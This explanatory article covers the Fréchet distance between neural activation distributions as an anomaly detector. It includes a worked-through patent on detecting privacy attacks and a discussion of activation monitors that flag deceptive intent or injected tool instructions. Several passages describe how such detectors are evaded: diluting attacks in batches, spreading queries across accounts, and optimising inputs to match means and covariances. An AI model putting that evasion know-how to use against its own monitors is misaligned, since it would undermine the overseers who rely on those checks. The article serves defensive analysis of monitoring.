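# Fréchet distance between neural activation distributions for detecting anomalous inputs

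## What the distance measures and how a detector uses it

The Fréchet distance between neural activation distributions is a single number that measures how differently a neural network responds to two groups of inputs. The first is a reference group whose inputs are already known to be, for example, all harmless or all attacks. The second is a group of new inputs. The network processes both groups, and the distance compares their activations, the numbers the network computes internally. The distance grows if the new group's activations have a different average from the reference group's or a different spread around that average, and an operator can treat a large value as an alarm. The formula is older than its use on neural networks. In machine learning it is best known from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score for image generators.

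### Activations, means and covariances

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is that input's activation at that layer. Its length, d, is often several thousand. A language model produces a separate activation for every token (a word or part of one), so the designer of a text detector must also choose whether to use only the last token's activation, average the activations over the whole text, or treat each token's activation as a separate data point.

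The activations of a thousand inputs at one layer form a cloud of points in d-dimensional space. The mean vector is the centre of the cloud, found by averaging each coordinate separately. The covariance matrix, which has d rows and d columns, describes the cloud's width and orientation. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, meaning their average squared deviations from the mean. The entry in row i and column j is positive if coordinates i and j tend to rise above their means together, and negative if one tends to rise while the other falls. A mean and a covariance fully specify a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution whose contours are ellipses in two dimensions and ellipsoids in more.

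### Reasons for looking inside the model

*GAVEL* (2026), a paper on rule-based monitoring of activations, points out that a filter that reads only a model's input and output text can miss an intent that the words disguise. Similarly, an attacker can change an image classifier's answer by changing pixels by amounts too small to notice.

Monitoring activations is also practical because the model has to compute them anyway. A monitor that reads them can flag a malicious request before an AI agent acts on it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes this approach as using the model's own computation, with no separate classifier to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which such monitors detected deceptive intent and high-stakes conversations, often sooner and with less computation than classifiers that read text.

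The monitors in that literature are mostly probes, small classifiers trained on labelled examples of what they should catch. A detector built on the Fréchet distance can work from a description of normal activations alone, without labelled attacks. Its reasoning is closer to that of *RangeAD*, in which Hinkamp et al. (2026) observe that a network's weights and training data together restrict the values each neuron takes on ordinary inputs, so a value outside the usual range is a sign of an anomalous input. RangeAD checks each neuron's range separately, while the Fréchet distance compares the centre and shape of the whole distribution of activations.

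The benefit of reading activations is less certain than these arguments imply. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a language model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's response. One monitor read activations from the model's original computation. The others read activations from the same model processing an altered transcript, which was a paraphrase, the same words packed into a single message, or the same conversation under a new system prompt. The monitor with the original computation narrowly outperformed all three. This shows that most of the useful signal survives when the model rereads the exchange, but not that plain text would have done as well, since every monitor read activations. Oldfield and colleagues also cite studies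 in which predictors that used activations brought no consistent improvement over text-only ones. These findings concern trained monitors and may not carry over to a comparison of means and covariances, but they are a good reason to check whether a text-based comparison on the same inputs would catch the same attacks as any given Fréchet detector.

### The least movement that turns one distribution into another

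Picture the reference activations as a heap of sand and the batch's activations as a second heap of equal mass. A transport plan lists where each grain of the first heap must go to produce the second. Square the length of every grain's journey, take the average, and search for the plan that makes this average as small as possible. That smallest average is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two distributions:

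W₂² = the least possible average of ‖X − Y‖²

Here X is a point of the first distribution, Y is the point of the second that the plan pairs with it, and ‖X − Y‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The search covers every plan that pairs the two distributions without changing either one.

Finding the best plan is in general a hard optimisation problem. For Gaussians it has an exact solution, and the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived the one-dimensional version in 1957. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, gives a translation of that paper. (Wu acknowledges relying extensively on language models, but the algebra is short enough to check by hand.) Let X and Y be two random numbers with means a and a′ and standard deviations σ and σ′, the standard deviation being the square root of the variance. Whatever the pairing, the average of (X − Y)² works out as

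(a − a′)² + σ² + σ′² − 2σσ′r

where r is the correlation between X and Y. The two distributions fix every quantity in this expression except r. The cheapest plan is therefore the one with the highest correlation. If the distributions differ only by a shift and a stretch, as any two Gaussians do, a perfect correlation of 1 is within reach: send each point to the point that lies equally many standard deviations from its own mean. The expression then collapses to (a − a′)² + (σ − σ′)². Fréchet noted that the same result holds for two uniform distributions, or for two Laplace distributions, so the bell shape as such is not what makes it work.

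Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, extended the result to any number of dimensions. Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982), in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*, solved the same problem from a different starting point, and noticed the other paper only when their own was already in proof. The squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussians is

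‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁^(1/2) S₂ S₁^(1/2))^(1/2))

Here m₁ and S₁ are the mean vector and covariance matrix of the reference set, and m₂ and S₂ are those of the batch. The mean term, ‖m₁ − m₂‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of the two means. The rest of the formula is the covariance term. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal, so Tr(S₁) is the total variance of the reference activations. The exponent 1/2 denotes a matrix square root, a matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. A matrix can have several square roots, and the formula uses the only one that is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line). *Procrustes Wasserstein Metric* (2025) includes this definition of the square root with the formula.

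The product at the end corresponds to 2σσ′ in the one-dimensional formula. Placing S₂ between two copies of S₁^(1/2) keeps the product symmetric, which makes the outer square root well defined. Dowson and Landau's abstract and PyTorch's function *torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance* use the shorter form (S₁S₂)^(1/2) instead. Both versions give the same trace, because S₁S₂ and the longer product have the same eigenvalues. Like most papers, PyTorch uses the name "Fréchet distance" for the squared distance. Anyone who copies a threshold from one system to another needs to know whether it applies to the distance or its square.

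Real activations may not be Gaussian. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the convention for image features, which is to apply the formula anyway. This amounts to comparing two Gaussians that have the same means and covariances as the data.

### An example by hand

Suppose the layer has two neurons (d = 2). The reference set has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 1), a matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the neurons have standard deviations of 2 and 1. The batch has mean (1, 0) and covariance diag(1, 1). Compared with the reference set, the first neuron's mean is higher by 1 and its standard deviation is half as large, while the second neuron's mean and standard deviation are unchanged.

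The mean term is (0 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² = 1.

For the covariance term, the square root of diag(4, 1) is diag(2, 1). Multiplying S₂ = diag(1, 1) on both sides by diag(2, 1) gives diag(4, 1), whose square root is again diag(2, 1). The matrix inside the trace is then diag(4, 1) + diag(1, 1) − 2 × diag(2, 1) = diag(1, 0), and its trace is 1. Olkin and Pukelsheim show that the best plan for diagonal matrices treats each coordinate separately and pairs it with its counterpart at perfect correlation, so a shortcut is to apply Fréchet's one-dimensional result to each neuron and add the results. This gives (2 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² = 1, as before.

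The squared Fréchet distance is 1 + 1 = 2, and the distance itself is about 1.41.

The sand picture gives the same answer. The plan that minimizes the average squared distance moves each reference point (x, y) to (1 + x/2, y). This halves the spread of the first neuron and moves its mean to 1, as required. Each point moves by 1 − x/2, and the square of that is 1 − x + x²/4. Over the reference set, x averages 0 and x² averages 4, so the average squared distance is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2.

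### The other Fréchet distance

A reader who looks up "Fréchet distance" will probably first find a different measure, the distance between two curves in geometry, which goes back to Fréchet's doctoral thesis of 1906. It is usually explained with a person walking along one curve and a dog along the other. Each may vary its speed but may not turn back, and the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. In the 1990s Alt and Godau found an efficient way to calculate it for curves made of straight segments, and the literature on algorithms for "the Fréchet distance" mostly concerns this problem.

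The Fréchet distance between two curves can be zero when the distance between the distributions they describe is not. Wu shows this with the quantile functions t and √t. A quantile function takes a level t between 0 and 1 and returns the value below which that fraction of a distribution lies. As curves on a line, both functions run from 0 to 1 without turning back, so the walker and dog can stay side by side and the distance is zero. As distributions they differ, and their squared Wasserstein-2 distance, the average of (t − √t)² over all levels t, is 1/30. Only the distance between distributions matters for activations, so "Fréchet distance" means that from here on. It is also called the Wasserstein-2 distance between Gaussians, and its covariance term is called the squared Bures or Bures–Wasserstein distance.

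### A basic detector

With the formula in hand, a detector takes five steps.

1. Choose a layer of the model.
2. Run the reference set through the model, and store the mean m₁ and covariance S₁ of its activations at that layer. The reference inputs themselves are no longer necessary after this.
3. Collect a batch of n new inputs and compute their mean m₂ and covariance S₂ at the same layer.
4. Put the two means and the two covariances into the formula.
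5. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

Computing the distance directly from sample means and covariances gives the plug-in estimate. Chen and colleagues study almost exactly this situation, where the reference distribution is fully known and the second is known only through n samples, although their purpose is to score image generators. The estimate's sampling error depends on n and d.

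The formula does not come with a threshold, and its value depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation for the same inputs quadruples the squared distance, so a value of 2 may be alarming at one layer and negligible at another. A sensible way to set the threshold is to split known benign inputs that were not used to compute m₁ and S₁ into many batches of the size the detector will use, and compute the distance for each batch. A threshold just above the 99th percentile of these distances will produce a false alarm on about one in a hundred benign batches, as long as the benign traffic does not change. If the reference set consists of known attacks, a small distance raises the alarm instead.

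The detector compares a batch of inputs with the reference, so an alarm means that the batch as a whole looks different, but does not show which inputs caused the difference. Shrinking the batch to a single input does not solve this problem. A single point has no spread, so S₂ is zero and the formula reduces to the squared distance of that point from m₁ plus the constant Tr(S₁). The result no longer takes into account how much normal activations vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean in units of the spread in each direction, is a better tool for single inputs.

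Grouping inputs also dilutes the signal from an attack. If one input in ten is an attack and the other nine match the reference, the batch mean moves only a tenth as far as it would if every input were an attack. The mean term is the square of that shift, so it falls to a hundredth. An attacker who can spread malicious requests thinly through ordinary traffic can therefore make them harder to detect.

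### How to score a detector

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of benign batches that trigger an alarm, and the true positive rate is the share of malicious batches that do. If 10 out of 1,000 benign batches and 80 out of 100 malicious ones trigger an alarm, the false positive rate is 1% and the true positive rate is 80%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one alone is little evidence of how well the detector works.

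When attacks are rare, these rates can make a detector seem more useful than it is. If the same detector checks 100,000 batches, of which 100 are malicious, it catches 80 of the malicious ones. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 benign batches, which produces 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in thirteen is a real attack.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious batch scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If three benign batches have squared distances of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.9, and two malicious ones have 1.5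 and 2.4, the malicious batch scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

On this scale, Oldfield and colleagues found that the original computation scored at most 0.014 higher than the strongest of their altered versions. Across four models, monitors with the original computation scored between 0.96 and 0.98, while monitors that worked from a paraphrase scored between 0.87 and 0.91.

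A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because AUROC includes performance at impractical thresholds, such as those at which half of all benign batches would trigger an alarm. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different fractions of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, so the detection rate at that level and the batch size used to measure it are worth looking for in any evaluation.

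## A published design: the 2025 patent on detecting privacy attacks

The basic detector treats a harmless user who sends the same kind of input all day much as it treats an attacker, because both produce activations far from the reference set. The remedy in US patent 12,328,331 is to compute a second Fréchet distance within each class the model predicts. HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems, filed the application in February 2025, and the patent office granted it that June. The patent, *Detection of privacy attacks on machine learning models* (Jia, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), describes a monitor that records the activations from a user's queries and periodically compares them with stored reference activations.

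### What a privacy attack is

A privacy attack queries a model to learn about its training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. *PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts drug doses for a disease, since anyone whose record is in the training data probably has the disease. In a model inversion attack, the attacker reconstructs a representative training example, such as the face that a recognition system associates with a name. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a language model to reproduce text it has memorised, which may include personal details.

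Many of these attacks need a lot of related queries, which give a batch detector a set of inputs to analyze. A model's answers tend to be more stable around its training examples than elsewhere. Even if the model returns only a label, with no confidence score, an attacker can test this stability by sending shifted or rotated copies of a picture and counting how often the label changes. The attacker can also alter the picture step by step until the label changes, then measure how much alteration was needed. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, the shifted copies took 5 queries per picture and the rotated copies took 11. Searching for the point where the label changes took roughly 4,000 to 5,000 queries, and reconstructing a single face took about 57,000.

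*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) examines the main families of privacy attacks and concludes that most seem less effective in the real world than a first reading of the literature suggests. That makes false alarms harder to justify in a monitor that can block legitimate users.

The main alternative is differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. Jia and colleagues object that it often takes a lot of resources, can make the model markedly worse, and is impractical for an outside company with no access to the training process. A monitor avoids all three problems because it doesn't change the model.

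### Where the reference activations come from

If the training data are available, Jia and colleagues run them through the model and store the activations from chosen layers, because they consider training data representative of legitimate inputs. The patent's claims also cover reference sets of known benign queries, known malicious queries, or both. With both, the monitor can check which set a batch resembles more, but the patent has no rule for a batch that is far from both.

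Membership inference works because models respond differently to examples they trained on and examples they did not. New benign queries may therefore lie some distance from a reference built from training data, a drawback the patent does not discuss. Benign data that the model never trained on would be a safer reference, or would at least be needed to check the thresholds.

An outside company may have no training data at all. For this case Jia and colleagues propose to manufacture approximate reference activations:

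1. Choose a layer, and treat everything from that layer to the output as a smaller network whose input is an activation vector.
2. Start from made-up activations. These can be plain random noise, or the activations of public data similar to the training data. If the chosen layer follows a batch-normalisation layer, which typically rescales activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they can be Gaussian noise with that mean and variance.
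3. Choose an output class and adjust the activations until the smaller network is confident of it. The quantity to reduce is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the class. It is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99.
4. Repeat for the other classes and store the results.

The justification is that models are typically most confident about the data they trained on. But a network can also be confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. The tools the patent suggests for step 3, the Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent, are best known for crafting inputs that mislead models. Raising confidence therefore does not guarantee the right mean and covariance, which the Fréchet distance needs.

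Model inversion is also a search for something that makes the model confident of a chosen class, as Ko and colleagues explain, though it usually searches over images instead of activations. A reference set built by the same kind of search could end up closer to an inversion attacker's queries than to an ordinary user's. The patent contains no experiment that tests whether this happens.

### The two-distance rule

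The overall distance is the one from the basic detector: it compares all of a user's recent queries with the whole reference set. For the class-conditioned distance, the monitor groups the queries by the class the model predicts and compares each group only with reference activations of the same class. (DriftLens, a system for noticing changes in a deployed model's data, also computes distances per label.)

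Jia and colleagues interpret a low overall distance as a sign of varied, benign queries. They interpret a low class-conditioned distance as a sign of many similar but benign queries, such as those from video surveillance. If both distances exceed their thresholds, the queries may be malicious, and the monitor can raise an alert, alter or block further queries, or cut off the sender's IP address.

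The patent does not explain how to combine several class distances into a single number to compare with the threshold. The following example uses an average weighted by the number of queries in each class, which is a natural choice.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an image classifier has two classes, cars and people. The monitored layer has a single neuron, so each squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The reference set contains equal numbers of cars and people. The neuron's activation has a mean of −3 for cars and 3 for people, with a standard deviation of 1 for each class. Across the whole reference set, the mean is therefore 0 and the variance is 1 + 3² = 10, or a standard deviation of about 3.16. Both thresholds are 1.

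| User | Activations of the queries | Overall distance (squared) | Class-conditioned distance (squared) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo app | Half cars (mean −2.8, s.d. 0.9), half people (mean 3.2, s.d. 0.9) | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |
| Car-park camera | All cars (mean −3.1, s.d. 0.7) | 15.7 | 0.10 | No |
| Attacker | Half labelled cars (mean −0.5, s.d. 0.3), half labelled people (mean 0.5, s.d. 0.3) | 6.7 | 6.7 | Yes |

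The camera's overall distance is (0 + 3.1)² + (3.16 − 0.7)² ≈ 15.7, because it never sends pictures of people. Its distance from cars alone is only (−3 + 3.1)² + (1 − 0.7)² = 0.10. The attacker is searching for points where the label changes, so their queries cluster near 0, where ordinary pictures of cars and people are rare. The camera's overall distance is more than twice the attacker's, so any threshold on overall distance alone that flags the attacker would also flag the camera.

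The class-conditioned distance, however, sorts all three users correctly on its own. The overall distance becomes useful when a model has many classes. A user who sends 1,000 varied pictures to a model with 1,000 classes may have only one picture in each. A single picture has no variance, which adds 1 to the distance in this example, and its squared deviation from the class mean adds another 1 on average. Even an ordinary car would therefore score 2 on average, twice the threshold. The overall distance pools all 1,000 pictures, so it can stay low and prevent the false alarm.

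Requiring both distances to be high also helps attackers, who need to keep only one of them low. If a model returns confidence scores, an attacker with a list of real records can send each one once and use the confidence to judge whether it was in the training set. The batch consists of ordinary, varied inputs, so neither distance is likely to rise much.

Repetitive traffic is harder still, because rotated copies of one photograph look a lot like frames from a fixed camera. Ko and colleagues found that an attacker can use actual video frames instead of rotated copies, and in their tests on two video datasets this attack inferred membership 87% to 91% of the time. They concluded that a monitor should flag such sequences, whereas the patent's class-conditioned distance is designed to let them through. The same frames can come from a security camera or an attacker, and no one can tell from the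 activations what the sender does with the model's answers.

The patent's first claim covers any distance-based analysis that combines an overall measure with a class-grouped one. The Fréchet versions appear in later claims, and claim 26 includes the two thresholds.

One sentence in the patent's description calls the overall distance "a measure of similarity between curves" that depends on the location and order of points along them. This describes the Fréchet distance between curves, but the inventors almost certainly meant the one between distributions, because everything else in the patent concerns distributions and its references include the paper that introduced FID. A programmer who implemented the sentence literally would get a result that changed with the order in which the queries arrived.

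### Setting the thresholds

The patent gives two ways to set the thresholds. An operator who has both benign and adversarial queries can choose the thresholds that optimise a measure such as the F1 score. An operator with only benign queries can set each threshold above the distances those queries produce.

F1 is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the missed attacks. It depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test. The detector in the earlier scoring example has an F1 of 0.84 when one batch in eleven is malicious, but 0.14 when one in a thousand is, with the same error rates. A threshold tuned on a test set with many attacks will probably be too low for real traffic.

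Calibrating only on benign data avoids that problem and doesn't require guessing what future attacks will look like. But if the threshold has to exceed every benign distance observed, a single odd batch can raise it, so the 99th percentile used for the basic detector is more stable. With that percentile, the false positive rate may be well below 1%, because an alarm here requires both distances to be high.

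### Identifying the record under attack

When the training data are available, Jia and colleagues also try to identify the record an attacker is targeting. For each training point, the monitor finds the k training points with the closest activations and stores their average distance from it. If a query's activation is closer to the training point's than this average, the monitor flags the point as a possible target. Enough flags on one point can trigger an alert.

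Ordinary queries will set off many of these flags. With 1,000 training points and one new benign query from the same distribution, each training point has 1,000 candidates for its nearest neighbour (the other 999 training points and the query), so the query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the nearest. Across all the training points, that averages one flag per benign query. Using more than one neighbour can only increase the number, because the average distance to several neighbours is at least as large as the distance to the nearest. A single flag is therefore weak evidence. The method depends on how many flags are needed for an alert, and the patent gives no value for this.

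### Adapting the design to language models

Comparing the activations of language models requires a lot of computation because their layers are very wide. The patented design therefore takes both the reference and query activations from a surrogate, a smaller model that imitates the monitored one.

Jia and colleagues suggest building the surrogate with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model with less compute. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The correction also reduces its input to a vector of 8 numbers before computing its output.

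The patent describes the resulting model as having far fewer neurons than the original, but LoRA by itself does not remove any neurons. The claimed saving makes most sense if the monitor records the short vector inside the correction, though the patent does not specify this. A surrogate also has to process every query separately, so the monitor can no longer reuse activations that the original model has already computed. Since the surrogate trains on data that are only similar to the original's, it may not have memorised the records under attack. Its activations could then lack signs of memorisation that would appear in the original model's.

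The other difficulty is that prompts have no obvious classes, so Jia and colleagues classify each prompt by the name of the function the model calls to answer it. If a chatbot calls a weather function to answer a question about London's weather, the prompt goes in the weather class. For ambiguous prompts they suggest a weighted vote among several models, or human labelling, and they split prompts that contain several tasks. This suits a customer-service bot with a fixed set of functions. It is less clear how to classify a prompt that the model answers without calling a function, as might well happen with a request to recite memorised text.

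### The evidence for the method

Jia and colleagues report that, in empirical results, the overall distance separated legitimate queries from adversarial ones, and the class-conditioned distance separated similar legitimate queries from adversarial ones. They also claim that their method needs less computation than conventional methods and has significantly lower false positive rates. But they don't name a dataset or report an error rate or batch size, so readers can't check these claims or compare them with other results. These omissions are not unusual in a patent, which has to explain how to make and use an invention but doesn't need to include a benchmark.

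HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in the claims. In *Securing AI Through Patented Innovation*, a post on the company's website, Pearcy (2025) presents HiddenLayer's 25 granted patents as the foundation of its products. One of these products offers protection against privacy leaks while a model is running. Pearcy calls the patents "tested, defensible innovations" but includes no test results.

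PrivMon, a 2023 system that the patent cites, is a useful contrast because Ko and colleagues published their measurements. It has no reference distribution and instead looks for similar images among the last 5,000 queries. It passes each incoming image through AlexNet, an older image classifier separate from the protected model, and finds the two closest matches. If their average distance from the new image is below a threshold, PrivMon treats the query as part of an attack. To keep up with a stream of queries, it uses a hashing method that gives similar images similar codes, so it does not have to compare each image with every stored one.

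The results below cover some of the attacks tested, and all use the same threshold. For membership inference, an attack success of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while for face reconstruction the baseline is 0.

| Attack | Dataset | AUROC of detection | Attack success without PrivMon | Attack success with PrivMon | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, label-flip search | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.500 | 0% |
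| Membership, shifted copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.882 | 0.793 | 0.535 | 1.9% |
| Membership, shifted copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.916 | 0.739 | 4.5% |
| Membership, rotated copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.951 | 0.938 | 0.573 | 3.8% |
| Face reconstruction | FaceScrub | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.100 | 0.1% |
| Face reconstruction | CelebA | 0.926 | 0.890 | 0.120 | 0% |

Blacklight, an earlier detector that compares pixels, scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on the shifted and rotated copies, which is close to guessing. This supports using a network's internal features over raw pixels, although the features here came from AlexNet, not the model under attack. The false positive rates are per query, so 4.5% means rejecting about one ordinary query in 22.

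Ko and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how PrivMon works. One attacked 2,500 pictures in parallel, so that related queries arrived far apart, and PrivMon missed 90% to 98% of the malicious queries. Enlarging the window to 100,000 queries reduced the misses to between 9% and 30%, with false positive rates of 5% to 10%. Another attacker altered the queries so that they no longer counted as similar under AlexNet. PrivMon then missed all of them, although the alterations also weakened the attack. On CIFAR-100, its success fell from 0.97 without a defence to at most 0.81. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that PrivMon handles only images and rejects benign users who send similar ones. The patent's class-conditioned distance addresses the second weakness.

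There appears to be no published test of the patented method. The closest measurements are in *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence against model stealing, where someone sends a classifier large numbers of images and trains a copy on its answers. The detector keeps the last 16 or 32 queries from each account and computes the class-conditioned squared Fréchet distance, averaged over classes and weighted by the number of queries in each, instead of the overall distance. Before the calculation, it moves each activation partway towards the means of the classes to which the model assigns high probability, to compensate for harmless differences such as lighting or resolution.

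With thresholds that accepted 95% of benign queries, the detector missed at most 0.03% of malicious queries for four of five image classifiers and 4.8% for the fifth, which had 100 classes. It missed 2% to 6% when the benign images came from a different source than the training data. A 5% false positive rate is high for a security monitor, so miss rates at a 1% false positive rate would be more informative.

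Mei and colleagues found that the overall distance alone performed poorly when benign users asked about only a few classes, while the class-conditioned version still worked well. This is good evidence for the patent's reason for adding a second distance, though it comes from a different kind of attack. Their hardest case is also consistent with the problem of sparse classes, because a window of 32 queries cannot cover 100 classes. In that case, without the adjustment to the activations, the detector missed over 30% of malicious queries at the same 95% acceptance level. Mei and colleagues, however, attribute the difficulty to the greater complexity of the task.

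These results probably overstate how well the same distance would detect privacy attacks. The simulated thieves sent images from other datasets, such as pictures of clothing for a classifier of handwritten digits, whereas a membership attacker sends near-copies of images that may be in the training set. A privacy attacker can also spread queries over accounts much more easily. Mei and colleagues estimate that a model thief who needs millions of queries would have to create thousands of accounts to evade their detector. Someone with five shifted copies of one photograph needs only five accounts to put a single copy in each window.

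## Which differences the distance registers

Every detector described so far depends on attacks changing the mean or covariance of the activations. Some changes in activations alter neither, and others alter them too little to affect the distance much. These limits come from the formula itself, so they are clearest if we assume the operator knows every mean and covariance exactly. Sampling error makes a real detector worse, but more data would not remove these limits.

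### A lower bound on the true distance

The formula gives the exact Wasserstein-2 distance between Gaussians, but activations may not be Gaussian. Gelbrich proved in 1990 that, for any two distributions with finite variances, the squared Fréchet distance is never larger than the true squared Wasserstein-2 distance, so any error is an underestimate. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues, 2021) points out that this bound is useful because the true distance is generally extremely hard to compute.

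The proof has two steps. The first separates the means from everything else. *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (Hamm and Korzeniowski, 2023) gives this step in full. Each point is its distribution's mean plus a deviation, so the average squared movement is ‖m₁ − m₂‖² plus the average squared difference between the paired deviations, because the cross terms average to zero. The mean term is therefore the same for every transport plan, whatever the shapes of the distributions.

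The second step is to minimize the average squared difference between the deviations. This equals Tr(S₁) + Tr(S₂) − 2Tr(K), where K holds the covariance of each coordinate of a reference point with each coordinate of the point that the plan pairs with it. Only K depends on the plan, so the difference is smallest when Tr(K) is largest. Tr(K) is limited because S₁, S₂ and K must together form a valid covariance matrix for all 2d coordinates of the pair. Olkin and Pukelsheim showed that the largest value this condition allows is the trace of the matrix square root in the formula. For Gaussians, some plan reaches this maximum, so the formula is exact. For distributions of other shapes, there may be no such plan, and then the smallest average squared distance under any plan is greater than the formula's value.

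The formula is still exact for many non-Gaussian pairs. Nguyen and colleagues prove this when shifting and stretching one distribution produces the other, even if the stretch differs between perpendicular directions. Hamm and Korzeniowski explain that the formula is also exact for two distributions with ellipsoidal contours whose density falls off from the centre in the same way.

A squared Fréchet distance of 50 means that the true squared distance between the batch and reference distributions is at least 50, even if the activations are not Gaussian. The two distributions must therefore differ, but the batch is not necessarily malicious, since a new language or a new camera can also shift activations.

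### Different distributions with a distance of zero

The formula gives zero if and only if the two distributions have the same mean and the same covariance, so distributions at distance zero can still differ in any other way.

Suppose a neuron's reference activations follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while in the batch the neuron outputs either −1 or 1, each half the time. The batch also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0. But turning the reference distribution into the batch's requires an average squared movement of at least 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40, which is achieved by moving each negative value to −1 and each positive value to 1.

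Hamm and Korzeniowski spread points evenly over a unit square centred on the origin, then rotate the square by 45 degrees to make a diamond. Each coordinate still has mean 0 and variance 1/12, and the two coordinates remain uncorrelated, so the formula gives 0. They calculate numerically that the true distance rises until the rotation reaches 45 degrees and then falls back, because a quarter turn maps the square onto itself. *FLD+* (2024), which proposes a different score for image generators, compares a single round Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians that has the same overall mean and covariance. A batch built from four templates, each repeated with small variations, could plausibly look like such a mixture.

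These are not rare coincidences. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that every distribution with finite variances and at least some spread has a counterpart with the same mean and covariance but a different distribution. Chen also built such a counterpart out of images. The starting point was 512 images of random noise, 64 pixels on a side. An optimiser adjusted the pixels so that the mean and covariance of the images' activations in Inception, the classifier behind FID, approached those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise. Their squared Fréchet distance from the reference photographs was 24.7, while 512 real photographs that were not in the reference set scored 58.6. (The real photographs score well above zero because 512 images give a poor estimate of a covariance in 2,048 dimensions.)

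This result matters for security because the optimiser changed only pixels, which an attacker also controls. However, the noise images only had to match the mean and covariance. An attacker's inputs must also carry out the attack, which is harder.

Larger samples do not help the Fréchet distance distinguish distributions that have the same mean and covariance. In another experiment, Chen compared real image features with an artificial set that has the same mean and covariance but forms two clusters. With 2,000 items in each sample, the squared distance from the real features was 24.5 for the artificial set and 24.3 for a second sample of real features. With 25,000 items, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. A test that Chen built from pairwise similarities between items distinguished the artificial set from the real features in all 20 repetitions with only 2,000 items.

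The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the usual alternative based on pairwise similarities, does not assume that the distributions are Gaussian. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) calls it more principled than the Fréchet distance because it compares all moments at once. The first moments of a distribution are the averages of its coordinates, the second moments are the averages of their squares and pairwise products, and so on for higher powers. But whether MMD compares all moments depends on the similarity formula. The version most common in image generation uses a polynomial of degree three, and Chen notes that it gives zero for any two distributions with the same first, second, and third moments.

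The Fréchet distance also doesn't show whether the spread of activations grew or shrank. If a neuron's reference standard deviation is 2, batches with standard deviations of 1 and 3 both have a covariance term of 1. The narrow batch might come from someone who sends near-copies of one input, and the wide one from someone who tries many strange inputs. An operator can compare Tr(S₁) with Tr(S₂) to see whether the total variance rose or fell.

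### The effect of scale

Suppose a layer has two neurons. On the reference set, neuron A has a standard deviation of 10 and neuron B has a standard deviation of 0.1. In the batch, A's mean is higher by 5 and B's by 0.5, with no change in spread. The squared distance is 5² + 0.5² = 25.25. Neuron A accounts for 99% of it, although A's mean moved by only half a standard deviation while B's moved by five standard deviations.

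Now multiply B's activations by ten, in the reference set and the batch alike. B's shift becomes 5 and the squared distance becomes 50. The inputs are the same as before, and the network's behaviour can be the same too. If B is a ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, a programmer can multiply its incoming weights and its bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The network then gives exactly the same answers, but the distance at this layer is different. (Rotating the whole activation space, by contrast, leaves the distance unchanged.)

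The directions in which activations vary most therefore tend to dominate the distance. This can be reasonable, since a large change in a layer's output often matters more to later layers than a small one. However, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) hypothesizes that the useful signal for detecting anomalies comes from directions that matter little for classification. In large layers, a few directions hold almost all the variance, so if the directions that carry this signal have low variance, the Fréchet distance gives them almost no weight.

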